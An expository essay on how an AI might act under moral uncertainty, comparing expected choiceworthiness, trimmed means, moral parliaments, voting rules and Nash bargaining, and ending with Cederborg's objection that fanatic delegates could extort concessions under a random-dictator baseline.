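In one example, a firefighting robot has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is in the right room. Four people live in the left room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room at −1 and the right room at −2. It has 1% credence in a deontological (duty-based) theory that scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though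 it has 99% credence in the theory that scores the left room higher.

Under the trimmed rule, the robot sorts the theories for each option by the score they give it. It then removes theories from both ends, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end, and averages the remaining scores. With a limit of 10%, the deontological theory drops out and the robot goes left. Trimming as much as possible leaves the median, a score with at most half the credence above it and at most half below. In the example with Theory 2's scores multiplied by ten, the medians are 0 for A, 100 for B and 50 for C, so B wins.

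Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is vulnerable to fanaticism. Whatever theories an agent starts with, and however small a credence is, other theories added with that credence could dictate its ranking of the options. Trimming prevents this when the added theories' total credence is within the trimming limit, and the median prevents it when that total is below 50%.

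This protection also means that when one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the median, however high the stakes they assign. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem a serious drawback and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. But with a 10% limit, a theory with 9% credence is excluded when its verdict is the most extreme, while one with 11% can still dominate. The comparison with statistics is also imperfect. Statisticians trim outliers partly because an extreme measurement may be an error, whereas an extreme moral verdict could be correct.

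### Bargaining before an imaginary lottery

So far the delegates have not negotiated. Newberry and Ord prefer Bostrom's arrangement, in which the delegates expect proportional chances voting but plurality decides.

Without a deal, Theory 1's delegates expect a 45% chance of A, worth 100 to them, and a 20% chance of B, worth 60. Their expected score is 0.45 × 100 + 0.20 × 60 = 57. Theory 2's delegates expect 49 and Theory 3's expect 37.5. Option B would give the three groups 60, 70 and 100, so all of them gain by agreeing to vote for it.

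Ordinary plurality voting could also produce this result, since Theory 2's delegates could join Theory 3's and elect B by 55 votes to 45. The lottery matters more when one theory has a majority, because no coalition can outvote it. Newberry and Ord claim that the lottery gives even strong majorities an incentive to make meaningful concessions.

If the seats are instead split 50, 30 and 20, Theory 1's delegates expect 62 from the lottery and only 60 from B, so they refuse to support B as a bloc. If all the delegates then vote for their favourites, A wins with 50 votes. A scores 0 under both Theory 2 and Theory 3, but their delegates expected 44 and 35 from the lottery. Believing in the lottery can therefore hurt minorities too, because they overestimate what they will get without a deal. With Theory 3 held at 20 seats, Theory 1's delegates reject B once they have more than 48 seats, which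 is still short of a majority.

B might still win through a more complicated deal. Suppose 30 of Theory 1's 50 delegates agree to vote for B if all 30 of Theory 2's delegates do the same. The delegates would then expect a lottery with an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of A. That lottery is worth 68 to Theory 1's delegates and 56 to Theory 2's, so both groups gain. But because plurality actually decides, B wins outright with 80 votes, and Theory 1's delegates get an outcome worth 60 to them, which they had refused earlier. The outcome depends on whether a theory's delegates may split their votes, as well as on the number of seats.

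Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness would miss. Suppose one theory scores two options at 100 and 10, another scores them at 10 and 100, and both score a third option at 50. The third option never has the highest expected choiceworthiness, whatever the credences and the exchange rate between the theories.

Delegates who expect a lottery would not agree on the third option either. This compromise offers each side 50, for a total of 100, while their expected values from the lottery always add up to 110, whatever the split of seats. At least one side would therefore do worse by accepting the compromise. With equal seats, both would, because each expects 55 from the lottery. A parliament could choose the compromise if its delegates disliked risk or bargained under different rules, but the prospect of a lottery alone would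 not give both sides a reason to accept it.

### What the impossibility theorems exclude

The economist Kenneth Arrow published a famous theorem in 1951 about rules that turn voters' rankings into a collective ranking. If there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, no rule can always produce a consistent collective ranking and also satisfy all three of these conditions:

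- If every voter prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y. This is the weak Pareto principle.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank X against Y. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single voter's preferences always determine the collective ranking.

The proof holds even if voters are imaginary, have no motives or carry unequal weight, so it applies to any moral parliament that uses only its delegates' rankings. In the example, plurality violates independence because removing C would lead Theory 2's delegates to vote for B, which would then beat A by 55 to 45. My Favourite Theory satisfies the first two conditions by making one theory a dictator.

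Range voting avoids the theorem because it uses scores as well as rankings. On a fixed common scale, adding D would not change the totals for A, B and C. But if the AI has to derive the scale from the available options, the order of B and C can again depend on D.

Even the weak Pareto principle can fail if an AI adjusts its credences to the circumstances. *Accounting for Context* (2026) identifies a class of rules for moral uncertainty that violate the principle when combined with some such adjustments. This could happen, for instance, if the AI used different credences for different options. Suppose a generous theory scores X at 60 and Y at 70, while a severe theory scores them at 10 and 20. An AI that used the generous theory to score X and the severe theory to score Y would compare 60 with 20 and choose X, even though both theories favour Y.

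In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under any voting rule that involves no chance, has no dictator and allows at least three options to win, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misrepresenting her preferences. In the example, instant run-off elects C, which Theory 1 scores at 0. If Theory 1's delegates falsely ranked B above A, B would win at once with 65 first places, and Theory 1 scores B at 60.

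MacAskill and colleagues do not consider strategic voting a problem for moral uncertainty, because the decision-maker already knows how each theory ranks the options and does not rely on reports that could be false. This is a good answer if an AI applies a formula to the theories' scores, but it does not cover simulated delegates who choose their own votes or a parliament of people who report their own wishes.

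If the lottery were real and delegates couldn't make deals, they would have no incentive to lie about their preferences. A delegate's ballot would affect the result only if it were drawn, so she would do best to name her favourite option. Newberry and Ord suggest that tactical voting could be avoided by stipulating what the delegates don't know, just as they stipulate that the delegates believe in the lottery. But capable delegates might not go on believing in it.

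### A parliament with a charity budget

Rethink Priorities built an online Moral Parliament Tool that applies several of these methods to charitable spending. Its delegates represent worldviews, which combine moral commitments with attitudes to risk. Each worldview has weights from 0 to 1 for different kinds of beneficiary, for present and future beings, for creating good things and preventing bad ones, and for values such as pleasure and justice.

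The tool contains 19 hypothetical projects, each with a profile of whom it helps and how. Each project also has a scale, which is roughly the value it would create if it succeeded and one cared fully about all its effects. Finally, each has probabilities of failing, doing unusually well or backfiring. The tool uses these figures to calculate how strongly each worldview supports each project.

The team modelled the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey of the community, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarian consequentialism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. The team gave two thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarians. A quarter of those seats went to negative utilitarians, who value preventing suffering but not creating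 pleasure.

This parliament considered nine projects. Three concerned global health and development: tuberculosis, direct transfers and the just treatment of humans. Three concerned animals: legal work for chickens, shrimp welfare and a project called Happier Animals Now. The other three addressed global catastrophes. One focused on pandemics, one focused on AI, and the third, the Cassandra Fund, would raise public awareness of existential threats.

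| Method | Recommended spending |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Strongly favours projects against global catastrophes |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Instant run-off | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace, in which each worldview spends its own share of the budget | One of the two widest spreads |
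| Nash bargaining | Very similar to Moral Marketplace |

The seats and the projects were the same each time, so the differences came from the methods and how the tool implements them. Under instant run-off, delegates vote on single projects, so one project had to receive the whole budget. The other methods in the table choose among ways of dividing it. The approval voting result also depends on a default setting, under which delegates approve any division that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one. Nash bargaining resembles Moral Marketplace partly because worldviews that fail to agree spend their own shares, and Rethink Priorities found that they rarely struck deals. The tool also assumes that extra money for a project does less and less good, which favors spreading the budget widely, but the team reports the same general patterns without that assumption.

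In a separate test, the team gave every worldview equal representation and multiplied the scale of the Cassandra Fund by ten, to represent a different estimate of what it would achieve. The fund had performed poorly under maximising expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. The first two methods now favoured it, but approval voting still did not. Under some worldviews, such as those that count only people alive now, a larger future added nothing to the fund's value. The team concludes that, given the worldviews popular among effective altruists, key uncertainties about the facts matter at least as much as moral uncertainty.

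Rethink Priorities does not present the portfolios as advice on where to give. The survey showed which view respondents identified with most, but not how uncertain they were. The team found it hard to agree on the numbers for worldviews and projects, even though the tool was mainly for teaching. The model may also fit deontologists badly, since they may care more about what is permissible than about amounts of value, and might behave differently in a parliament.

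The reported comparison does not include Newberry and Ord's imaginary lottery. The most similar method it includes is Moral Marketplace, which divides money in proportion to credence, whereas the lottery divides chances. A superintelligence may face choices that are harder to divide than money, such as whether to create a successor.

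## Which theories get seats, and how many

Rethink Priorities used a survey to fill its parliament, then divided the utilitarian seats among several kinds of utilitarians. Anyone who builds a parliament for an AI must also decide which moral views to list, when to treat two of them as one theory, and how many delegates to give each.

### When two views are one theory

How theories are counted matters most under My Favourite Theory. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism has to follow egoism once she divides utilitarianism into ten equally likely variants, even though she has only described the same moral outlook in finer detail.

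To apply the rule, the agent needs a principle of individuation, which determines when two views count as versions of one theory. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two views are the same theory if and only if the agent is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things.

This principle has a rationale, since a person can ignore a distinction that could never affect what she does. But it is demanding, because two variants of utilitarianism count as one theory only if she is certain that she will never face a case in which they disagree. An AI that expects to make a vast number of decisions, many of a kind nobody has faced before, could almost never be certain of this, so it would have to treat nearly every variant as a separate theory.

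MacAskill and colleagues object that the principle leaves any real decision-maker with very little credence in her favourite theory. They imagine Tracy, who can produce a larger total benefit distributed unequally or a slightly smaller one distributed equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Since she does not know exactly how much more, she splits the 98% evenly among 98 versions of prioritarianism. The equal distribution is better on all of them, but they count as separate theories because they disagree in some rare cases. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the unequal distribution, although she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

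Gustafsson replies with a dilemma. If the objection assumes that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which can lead an agent through a cycle of choices that leaves her worse off. If it assumes that the 98 versions belong together, then theories can be grouped in a non-arbitrary way, and My Favourite Theory can use that grouping. He adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact prioritarian weighting, may be justified because arbitrariness is a drawback.

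This last point involves double counting, because Tracy's 98% credence already reflects everything that can be said against prioritarianism, including its arbitrary weighting. The dilemma is a better reply, but anyone who accepts its second half still has to produce the better principle. Gustafsson has suggested grouping theories whose values can be compared with one another and following the group with the most credence. MacAskill and colleagues answer that if Tracy's versions of prioritarianism cannot be compared, she will again have to follow utilitarianism.

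### Delegates who vote as individuals

Newberry and Ord claim that a parliament escapes the problem because its delegates can vote as individuals. The result is the same whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism or nine represent each of ten variants, if all the variants rank the options the same way. Tracy's case supports their claim, since 98 of her delegates vote for the equal distribution and two against it, however one groups them.

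The variants may disagree when there are more options. Suppose Tracy can divide a sum of money between two people in any proportion. Both start with nothing, and the first gets twice as much wellbeing from each pound as the second. Utilitarianism gives everything to the first. In a simple family of prioritarian theories, a person's wellbeing *w* has the value *w*^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1 and a lower *a* gives more priority to the worse off. The best division gives the first person 61% of the money if *a* is 0.4, 67% if it is 0.5 and 74% if it is 0.6. These three prioritarian theories would all favour an equal division if the only alternative were giving everything to the first person.

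If Tracy's 98 versions use different values of *a* between 0.4 and 0.6, each prioritarian delegate votes for her own division. Under plurality voting, the utilitarian plan then wins with two votes to one for each of the others, even though 98 delegates think it worse than an equal division. Similarly, for the agent with 90% credence in utilitarianism, if each variant of utilitarianism has its own best plan, each of those plans gets nine votes and egoism wins with ten.

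My Favourite Option also selects the egoist plan, which has a 10% chance of being permissible, while each utilitarian plan has only 9%. The problem now comes from looking only at each delegate's first choice, rather than from how one counts theories. The Borda rule and instant run-off both select a utilitarian plan because they also take into account that 90 delegates rank the egoist plan last.

An AI would meet this problem often. Kira had three dishes to choose from, but an AI that can write thousands of slightly different plans will usually find that closely related theories rank different plans first. Their votes will split more as the AI gets better at finding each theory's ideal plan.

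Rounding can also deprive a theory of influence. Newberry and Ord suggest one delegate for each percentage point of credence, with a larger parliament if the credences include fractions. Suppose an AI instead kept to 100 seats and rounded down. If it divided Tracy's prioritarianism into 980 versions with 0.1% credence each, none would get a delegate, and utilitarianism would hold the only two occupied seats.

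### Whether the variants would join forces

Delegates can negotiate before they vote, so the ten utilitarian variants might agree on a single plan. Suppose each variant scores its own plan at 100, the other variants' plans at 99 and the egoist plan at 0. If the utilitarian delegates know that plurality will decide, they have a strong reason to cooperate. Two variants that vote together have 18 votes, enough to beat egoism, and the one that gives up its plan gets 99 instead of 0.

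But Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, so the utilitarian delegates expect one of their plans to win with 90% probability whether or not they cooperate. Without a deal, the expected value for each variant is 0.09 × 100 + 0.81 × 99 = 89.19. If all 90 delegates vote for one variant's plan, the expected value is 90 for that variant and 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 for the other nine. The delegates for those nine therefore refuse, and no other division of the 90 votes among the ten plans would make every variant better off. Egoism then wins the real count with ten votes. The imaginary lottery is supposed to protect minorities from a majority, but here it removes the majority's reason to unite and lets a theory with 10% of the seats win.

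A good compromise would solve the problem. If every variant scored an eleventh plan at 99.5, each would expect 89.55 from supporting it, so they would all agree. Tracy's prioritarians have a compromise like this. On their theories, extra money does less good the more someone already has, so each prefers the average of their favourite divisions to a lottery between them. Other choices can't be averaged. If the variants disagree about which of ten successor AIs to build, there may be no eleventh design that suits them all.

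Another solution would be a utilitarian party that told its members how to vote, but someone would have to decide which delegates belonged to it. Newberry and Ord observe that My Favourite Theory's need to decide what counts as a single theory becomes, in a parliament, a need to group delegates into parties.

### Copies of a theory in a bargain

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) replaces voting with the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the option that maximizes the product of the theories' gains over the disagreement point, each raised to the power of the theory's credence. Splitting a theory into identical copies that share its credence does not change the result. If utilitarianism has 90% credence and an option gives it a gain of *g*, it contributes *g*^0.9 to the product. Ten copies with 9% credence each contribute *g*^0.09,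 and multiplying these ten terms also gives *g*^0.9.

This argument covers only exact copies. The next example has two plans, with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival theory.

| | Utilitarianism (60%) | Rival theory (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 90 | 0 |
| Plan X | 100 | 2 |
| Plan Y | 91 | 100 |

Plan X has a product of 10^0.6 × 2^0.4, or about 5.3. Plan Y has a product of 1^0.6 × 100^0.4, or about 6.3, so Y wins. If half of the utilitarian credence instead belongs to a variant that scores Y at 90.1 and otherwise agrees with the original, that variant's gain from Y is 0.1 instead of 1. Y's product falls to 3.2, and X wins. A variant with only 1% credence could exclude Y by scoring it at 89.9, because an agreement can't be worse for any theory than the disagreement point.

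The result changes so abruptly because the parliament has to choose one plan outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also let the theories agree on a lottery between options. With lotteries allowed, the change from 91 to 90.1 raises X's chance of winning only from about 57% to about 59%. Near-copies may also move the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider one in which each theory's favourite option is drawn with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. If a theory split into variants with different favourites, the draw would include more options. How much this would distort the bargain is an open question.

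### Copies of an option

Copies of theories do not affect the Borda rule either, since two copies with 30 delegates each cast the same ballots as one theory with 60, but copies of options can change the winner. Suppose 60 delegates prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins by 60 points to 40. Then B′ is added, a slightly worse version of B that every delegate ranks just below B. The 60 now rank A, B, B′, and the 40 rank B, B′, A. A gets 120 points and B gets 60 + 80 = 140, so B wins. Adding B′ helps B because every delegate gives B an extra point for ranking above B′, whereas under plurality a near-copy can only take votes from the option it resembles.

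MacAskill and colleagues' proposal to weight each option by its share of the space of possibilities also applies here, and it makes copies of an option split the original's weight. Their version of the Borda rule scores an option by taking the number of options a theory ranks below it and subtracting the number ranked above it, which allows for ties. Adding up the weights of those options instead of counting them repairs the rule.

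Splitting an option's weight among its exact copies prevents the copies from changing the winner. Suppose 70 delegates rank three options A, B, C and 30 rank them B, C, A. Each delegate gives an option a score equal to the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. A beats B by 80 to 60. If someone adds a duplicate of C that every theory ranks level with C, B beats A by 160 to 120. If C and its duplicate share C's original weight, A wins again by 80 to 60.

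However, it does not stop B′ from putting B ahead of A. If A has a weight of ½, and B and B′ have ¼ each, B scores 15 and A scores 10, because all 100 delegates still give B credit for beating its inferior copy. A regains the lead, by 35 to 15, if it also has an inferior copy and all four options have equal weight. An AI that writes its own list of options might therefore favour the ones it had worked out in most detail, unless it explored them all equally thoroughly.

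### Where the credences come from

The discussion so far has taken the credences as given. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a decision-maker should use the credences she actually has or the ones she ought to have based on the evidence, and they don't discuss how likely each theory is. Someone who builds an AI has to answer both questions.

They also believe that their account would work just as well with imprecise credences. A parliament may be more sensitive to imprecision. If ten utilitarian variants, each favouring a different option, share the rest of the seats equally, egoism wins under plurality voting when its credence is above one eleventh (about 9.1%) and loses when it is below, and hardly anyone could defend a credence in egoism that precise.

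A survey is an obvious source of credences. In *Accounting for Context*, Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil treat a theory's credence as the proportion of people who endorse it. But this proportion doesn't measure how confident those people are. Suppose 100 people each have 51% credence in utilitarianism and 49% in Kantianism. Surveying them on which theory they favour would give utilitarianism every seat in a 100-seat parliament, while surveying them on their credences would give it 51.

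Developers could instead consult moral philosophers, who know the arguments better. They would still have to decide which philosophers to trust, and they could not check the philosophers' past moral judgements against outcomes, as they could with weather forecasts.

The AI could also form its own credences. Suppose its training leaves it with 95% credence in a theory when the evidence supports only 40%. If its actual credences determine the seats, that theory gets 95% of them. Telling the AI to use the credences that the evidence supports would not help, because it would rely on its own judgement of the evidence. Someone outside the AI would have to notice the mistake, and she would need her own view of how likely the theory is.

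None of these sources provides much information about theories that nobody has thought of. Suppose an AI has 15% credence that the true theory is missing from its list. It cannot appoint delegates for that theory, because it does not know how they would vote. If it leaves 15 of 100 seats empty, a theory with 45% credence holds 45 of the 85 occupied seats, a majority. Developers could fill the empty seats with delegates who oppose irreversible decisions, so that a theory discovered later could still affect what the AI does. This seems sensible when waiting does little harm, but the delay might be wrong according to the unknown theory.

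A theory doesn't have to be complete to have delegates. MacAskill and colleagues allow a "theory" to be only partly specified, or to be a single moral consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. An AI could then give weight to a new idea before anyone had developed it into a full theory. But the idea's delegates would have no opinion on most issues, so someone would have to decide what they should do with their votes.

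Whoever lists the theories can influence the result, even without choosing the credences. Rethink Priorities gave every worldview equal representation in one of its tests. With equal representation, utilitarianism would get half the seats if the list contained only utilitarianism and egoism, but ten elevenths if the list named ten variants of utilitarianism separately. If seats are instead assigned by credence, splitting utilitarianism leaves its total share unchanged but can divide its votes among the variants under plurality voting. Splitting a theory could therefore help it under one arrangement and make it lose under the other, and someone who saw only the list could not tell which.

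### Credences that depend on the option

People in moral surveys usually judge simplified dilemmas that leave out most of the circumstances. Szabo and Modgil argue that an AI should therefore adjust the credences to its situation. A theory might deserve less weight when the AI lacks the computing power to apply it, when the distant consequences are uncertain, or when the theory's rules weren't designed for the situation. A superintelligence would have less trouble with computing power, but it might face unfamiliar situations more often.

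Their example is another firefighting robot, this time in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can deal with only one of two fires. The left room contains scarce insulin, which many diabetics will need if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will continue, but it lacks the time and computing power to forecast this reliably.

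The robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, on which an act's consequences determine whether it is right. It has 40% in two-level utilitarianism, which requires following established rules where they apply and calculating consequences elsewhere. Szabo and Modgil give each theory a reliability factor for each room. A rule about saving lives covers the right room, so two-level utilitarianism has a factor of 1 there. The other three judgements depend on the robot's poor calculations and have a factor of 0.1. The robot multiplies each credence by its factor and rescales each room's results to add up to one.

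| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 60% | 1 | 13% | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 40% | 4 | 87% | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

For the left room, both factors are 0.1, so the credences stay the same and the total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, multiplying the credences by the factors gives 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to 13% and 87%, and the total is about 2.61. The robot goes right even though both theories score the left room higher, which violates the weak Pareto principle.

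Szabo and Modgil explain the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data, and they do not regard it as a defect. A university can admit a higher proportion of women than of men in every department and still admit a lower proportion of women overall, if women apply more often to the departments that reject most applicants. Similarly, the robot judges the left room mainly by the theory that gives low scores and the right room mainly by the one that gives high scores.

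The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. Suppose we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, making them 1 and 0. The theory still favours the left room by one point. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, many theories determine only how the differences between options compare, so adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change them. Yet the totals are now 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. A change like this makes no difference to the decision when the credences are the same for every option.

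The robot might still be right to save the patient, because in the example a more thorough analysis would have predicted that the blockade would end fairly soon. But the insulin would then save fewer lives, which is a reason to lower both theories' scores for the left room. If two-level utilitarianism's score for that room fell from 4 to 2, the theory would favour the right room, and the robot could go there without overruling a unanimous verdict.

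A parliament could avoid the violation by fixing its seats once for the whole decision. All its delegates would then vote for the left room if both theories favoured it. Adjusting the credences separately for each option also gives great power to whoever sets the reliability factors. Szabo and Modgil prove that a suitable choice of factors can turn any initial credences into any others, provided none is zero. A developer could therefore survey moral opinion honestly and then cancel the results by adjusting the factors.

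## Bargaining, the disagreement point and threats

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace voting with the Nash bargaining solution. It gives exact answers, but only after someone has chosen a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. Because the delegates are imaginary, there is no real negotiation whose failure we could observe, and no fact determines which disagreement point is correct.

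### The Nash solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked which deal two people should reach when both can gain from cooperating but each would prefer a different deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as the players. Theory 1 has credence *p*₁, gives option *a* a choiceworthiness of *u*₁(*a*) and gives the disagreement point a choiceworthiness of *d*₁, and likewise for the other theories. The solution is the option with the highest value of

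(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

with one term for each theory. Each theory scores a lottery between options by its average.

The formula requires no intertheoretic comparisons. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies that theory's term by the same amount for every option, so the same option still wins. Adding a constant to the scores also changes nothing, because it cancels when the disagreement score is subtracted. Under range voting, by contrast, multiplying one theory's scores by ten changed the winner. The model does assume that each theory specifies how much better one option is than another and ranks risky options by expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that this excludes some theories, such as one that evaluates every gamble by its worst possible result, but maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

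Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only Nash's original solution satisfies:

- Rescaling a player's scores makes no difference.
- No available alternative is better for one player and at least as good for the rest.
- Players in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing an option that would have lost anyway makes no difference.

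The original formula has no credences in it, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version with the exponents added.

They illustrate the formula with three options. Theory 1 and Theory 2 score the first option (1, 0), the second (0.7, 0.7) and the third (0, 1). If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the second option beats the other two, and every lottery among the three, whenever Theory 1's credence is between 0.3 and 0.7. A small move from the second option towards (1, 0) gains Theory 1 about 0.43% for each 1% that Theory 2 loses, because Theory 1 has 0.3 to gain and Theory 2 has 0.7 to lose. The move raises the product only if 0.43 times Theory 1's credence exceeds Theory 2's credence, that is, when Theory 1's credence is above 0.7.

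If the scores were on a common scale, maximising expected choiceworthiness would choose the compromise over the same range of credences. The two rules differ when the credence in Theory 1 is above 0.7. At 0.9, maximising expected choiceworthiness chooses Theory 1's favourite option, whereas the Nash solution is a lottery with a one in three chance of the compromise. That lottery is worth 0.9 to Theory 1 and 0.23 to Theory 2.

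### What happens if the talks fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points. One gives each theory the score of its own worst outcome, even if no single option is worst for every theory. Another is the random dictator, a lottery between the theories' favourite options, weighted by credence. This is the lottery that Bostrom's delegates expect. A third is fixed from outside, for example as the result of doing nothing.

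The choice of disagreement point matters even in the simple case above. With a random dictator as the disagreement point, the middle option wins outright only if Theory 1's credence is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

It can also matter which options count towards a theory's worst outcome. In another of their examples, Abdullah runs a grant programme and has received four applications. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

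| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the migraine research, because both theories prefer the cash transfers. But suppose the two theories are equally likely and the disagreement point is each theory's worst score among all the applications. Without the migraine research, that point is (10, 0), and disease eradication wins. With it, the point falls to (−50, 0), and cash transfers win. Failing to agree is now so much worse under the all-species theory that its delegates will accept their least favourite of the three serious proposals.

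Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest leaving out any option that another option beats on one theory and at least matches on all the others. That brings back disease eradication. The same fix works for maximising expected choiceworthiness with normalised scores, so they consider the two approaches equal on this point. A random dictator would change Abdullah's decision again, to a lottery between disease eradication (78%) and the leaflets (22%).

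### Why hostility pays

Leaving out dominated options does not help when a theory truly favours the option that others find terrible. Suppose Theory 1 has 90% credence and Theory 2 has 10%, and the options are again (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). A random dictator would give them expected scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The Nash solution is a lottery with a 16% chance of the compromise and an 84% chance of Theory 1's favourite. This gives them about 0.95 and 0.11, so Theory 2 gains almost nothing from the deal.

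Suppose that Theory 1 scores Theory 2's favourite option at −10 instead of 0, and that nothing else changes. The random dictator is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1 to Theory 1, and still 0.1 to Theory 2. Theory 1's delegates have much more to lose if the talks fail, so they give up more to reach a deal. The chance of the compromise rises to about 50%, and the scores become 0.85 for Theory 1 and 0.35 for Theory 2. Theory 2's score has tripled, and its gain over the disagreement point has risen from 0.013 to 0.247, although its credence is the same and no new argument supports it. If Theory 1 scored the option at about −25, Theory 2 would get the compromise for certain.

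The other disagreement points give different results.

| Disagreement point | Scores if Theory 2's favourite is (0, 1) | Scores if Theory 2's favourite is (−10, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 0.95 and 0.11 | 0.85 and 0.35 |
| Each theory's worst outcome | 0.90 and 0.23 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| Doing nothing, if both theories score it 0 | 0.90 and 0.23 | 0.90 and 0.23 |

Using each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point makes the problem worse, because the terrible option then sets Theory 1's disagreement score with certainty instead of with a 10% chance. Using "do nothing" as the disagreement point removes the reward for hostility in this example, because Theory 2's favourite no longer affects it.

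Greaves and Cotton-Barratt noticed a general form of this weakness when they asked whether the Nash solution could be fanatical. Suppose a theory with 99% credence favours option A and a theory with 1% credence favours option B. Usually B gets at most a small chance of being chosen. But it can win outright if the disagreement point is far worse on the likelier theory and hardly worse on the unlikely one. If disagreement is no better or worse than A on the unlikely theory, B wins once, on the likelier theory, the drop from B to disagreement is more than 99 times the drop from A to B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the likelier theory then has a very weak bargaining position, and that this won't reassure anyone worried about fanaticism.

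### Fanatics and heretics

Thomas Cederborg illustrated the objection in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a 2023 post about the proposal to give every living person an extrapolated delegate. Suppose a few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. All the delegates must act as though a lottery will decide the vote, so the fanatics' few votes for maximum punishment seem to have a real chance of succeeding. The other delegates will accept a lesser punishment to remove that chance.

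The lesser punishment could still be appalling. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed so that she cares about them as much as possible, and tortures them for 10^15 subjective years. The heretics agree to this because a superintelligence could invent something far worse. The same mechanism works even when the final deal includes no torture. In a comment, Cederborg describes Steve, who wants everyone else punished but will settle for extra influence over distant galaxies. The more severe the punishment he wants, the more influence he gets.

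Yudkowsky, whose proposal the parliament was meant to complete, accepted the objection in a signed note on the Arbital entry. A comment on Cederborg's post reproduces the note. He imagines that 1% of people would sincerely prefer to create Hell for everybody else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. He concludes that they "can steal the entire future" if the baseline is a random dictator, and considers this reason enough to reject that baseline.

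On his figures, the 1% could demand everything. Suppose the other 99% score controlling all resources at 1, controlling none at 0 and Hell at −100. The lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them, so they would rather give up everything than risk it. The credence-weighted Nash solution would require a much smaller concession. If the fanatics score Hell and total control at 1 each, and each side's score rises in proportion to its share of resources, the fanatics get 2% of the resources instead of 1%. To take everything under that formula, they would need a Hell that the 99% score at about −9,900. The formula therefore reduces the extortion without preventing it, and Cederborg argues that an AI could probably imagine a Hell that bad. Setting a minimum score for any outcome would also limit the concessions.

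Several replies deny that the scenario is realistic. One commenter thinks that nobody would still want eternal torture after proper reflection, that fanatics are too rare to matter, and that future minds may not suffer more intensely than they enjoy. Cederborg answers that in any population, the parliament would give a bonus to whoever most wanted to hurt others. Rare fanatics could also still win a large concession, because a small chance of their becoming dictator, multiplied by a large enough harm, is a large expected harm.

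Another commenter says that a well-designed procedure should make threats unprofitable. A ban on threats would stop a delegate from demanding a concession in return for dropping a plan she had adopted only to frighten people. But Cederborg's fanatics would vote for punishment even if doing so influenced nobody, because they believe it is right. In a parliament of theories, a perfectly faithful delegate could be hostile only in this sincere way, so a rule against insincere threats would not solve the problem.

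Two further suggestions are to let people have all knowledge of themselves erased from others' minds, and to forbid any outcome that contains someone who does not consent to being there. Cederborg agrees that these rules would prevent some bad outcomes. But the fanatics object to any world run by an AI that lets heretics go unpunished, whether or not they remember particular heretics.

Cederborg's remedy changes which preferences count. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if that preference expressed concern for his wellbeing or Steve approved of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten him with maximum punishment. Cederborg thinks safety requires giving each person some influence over which preferences about them count, though this is far from sufficient, and he argues that no AI built to do what a group wants can provide it.

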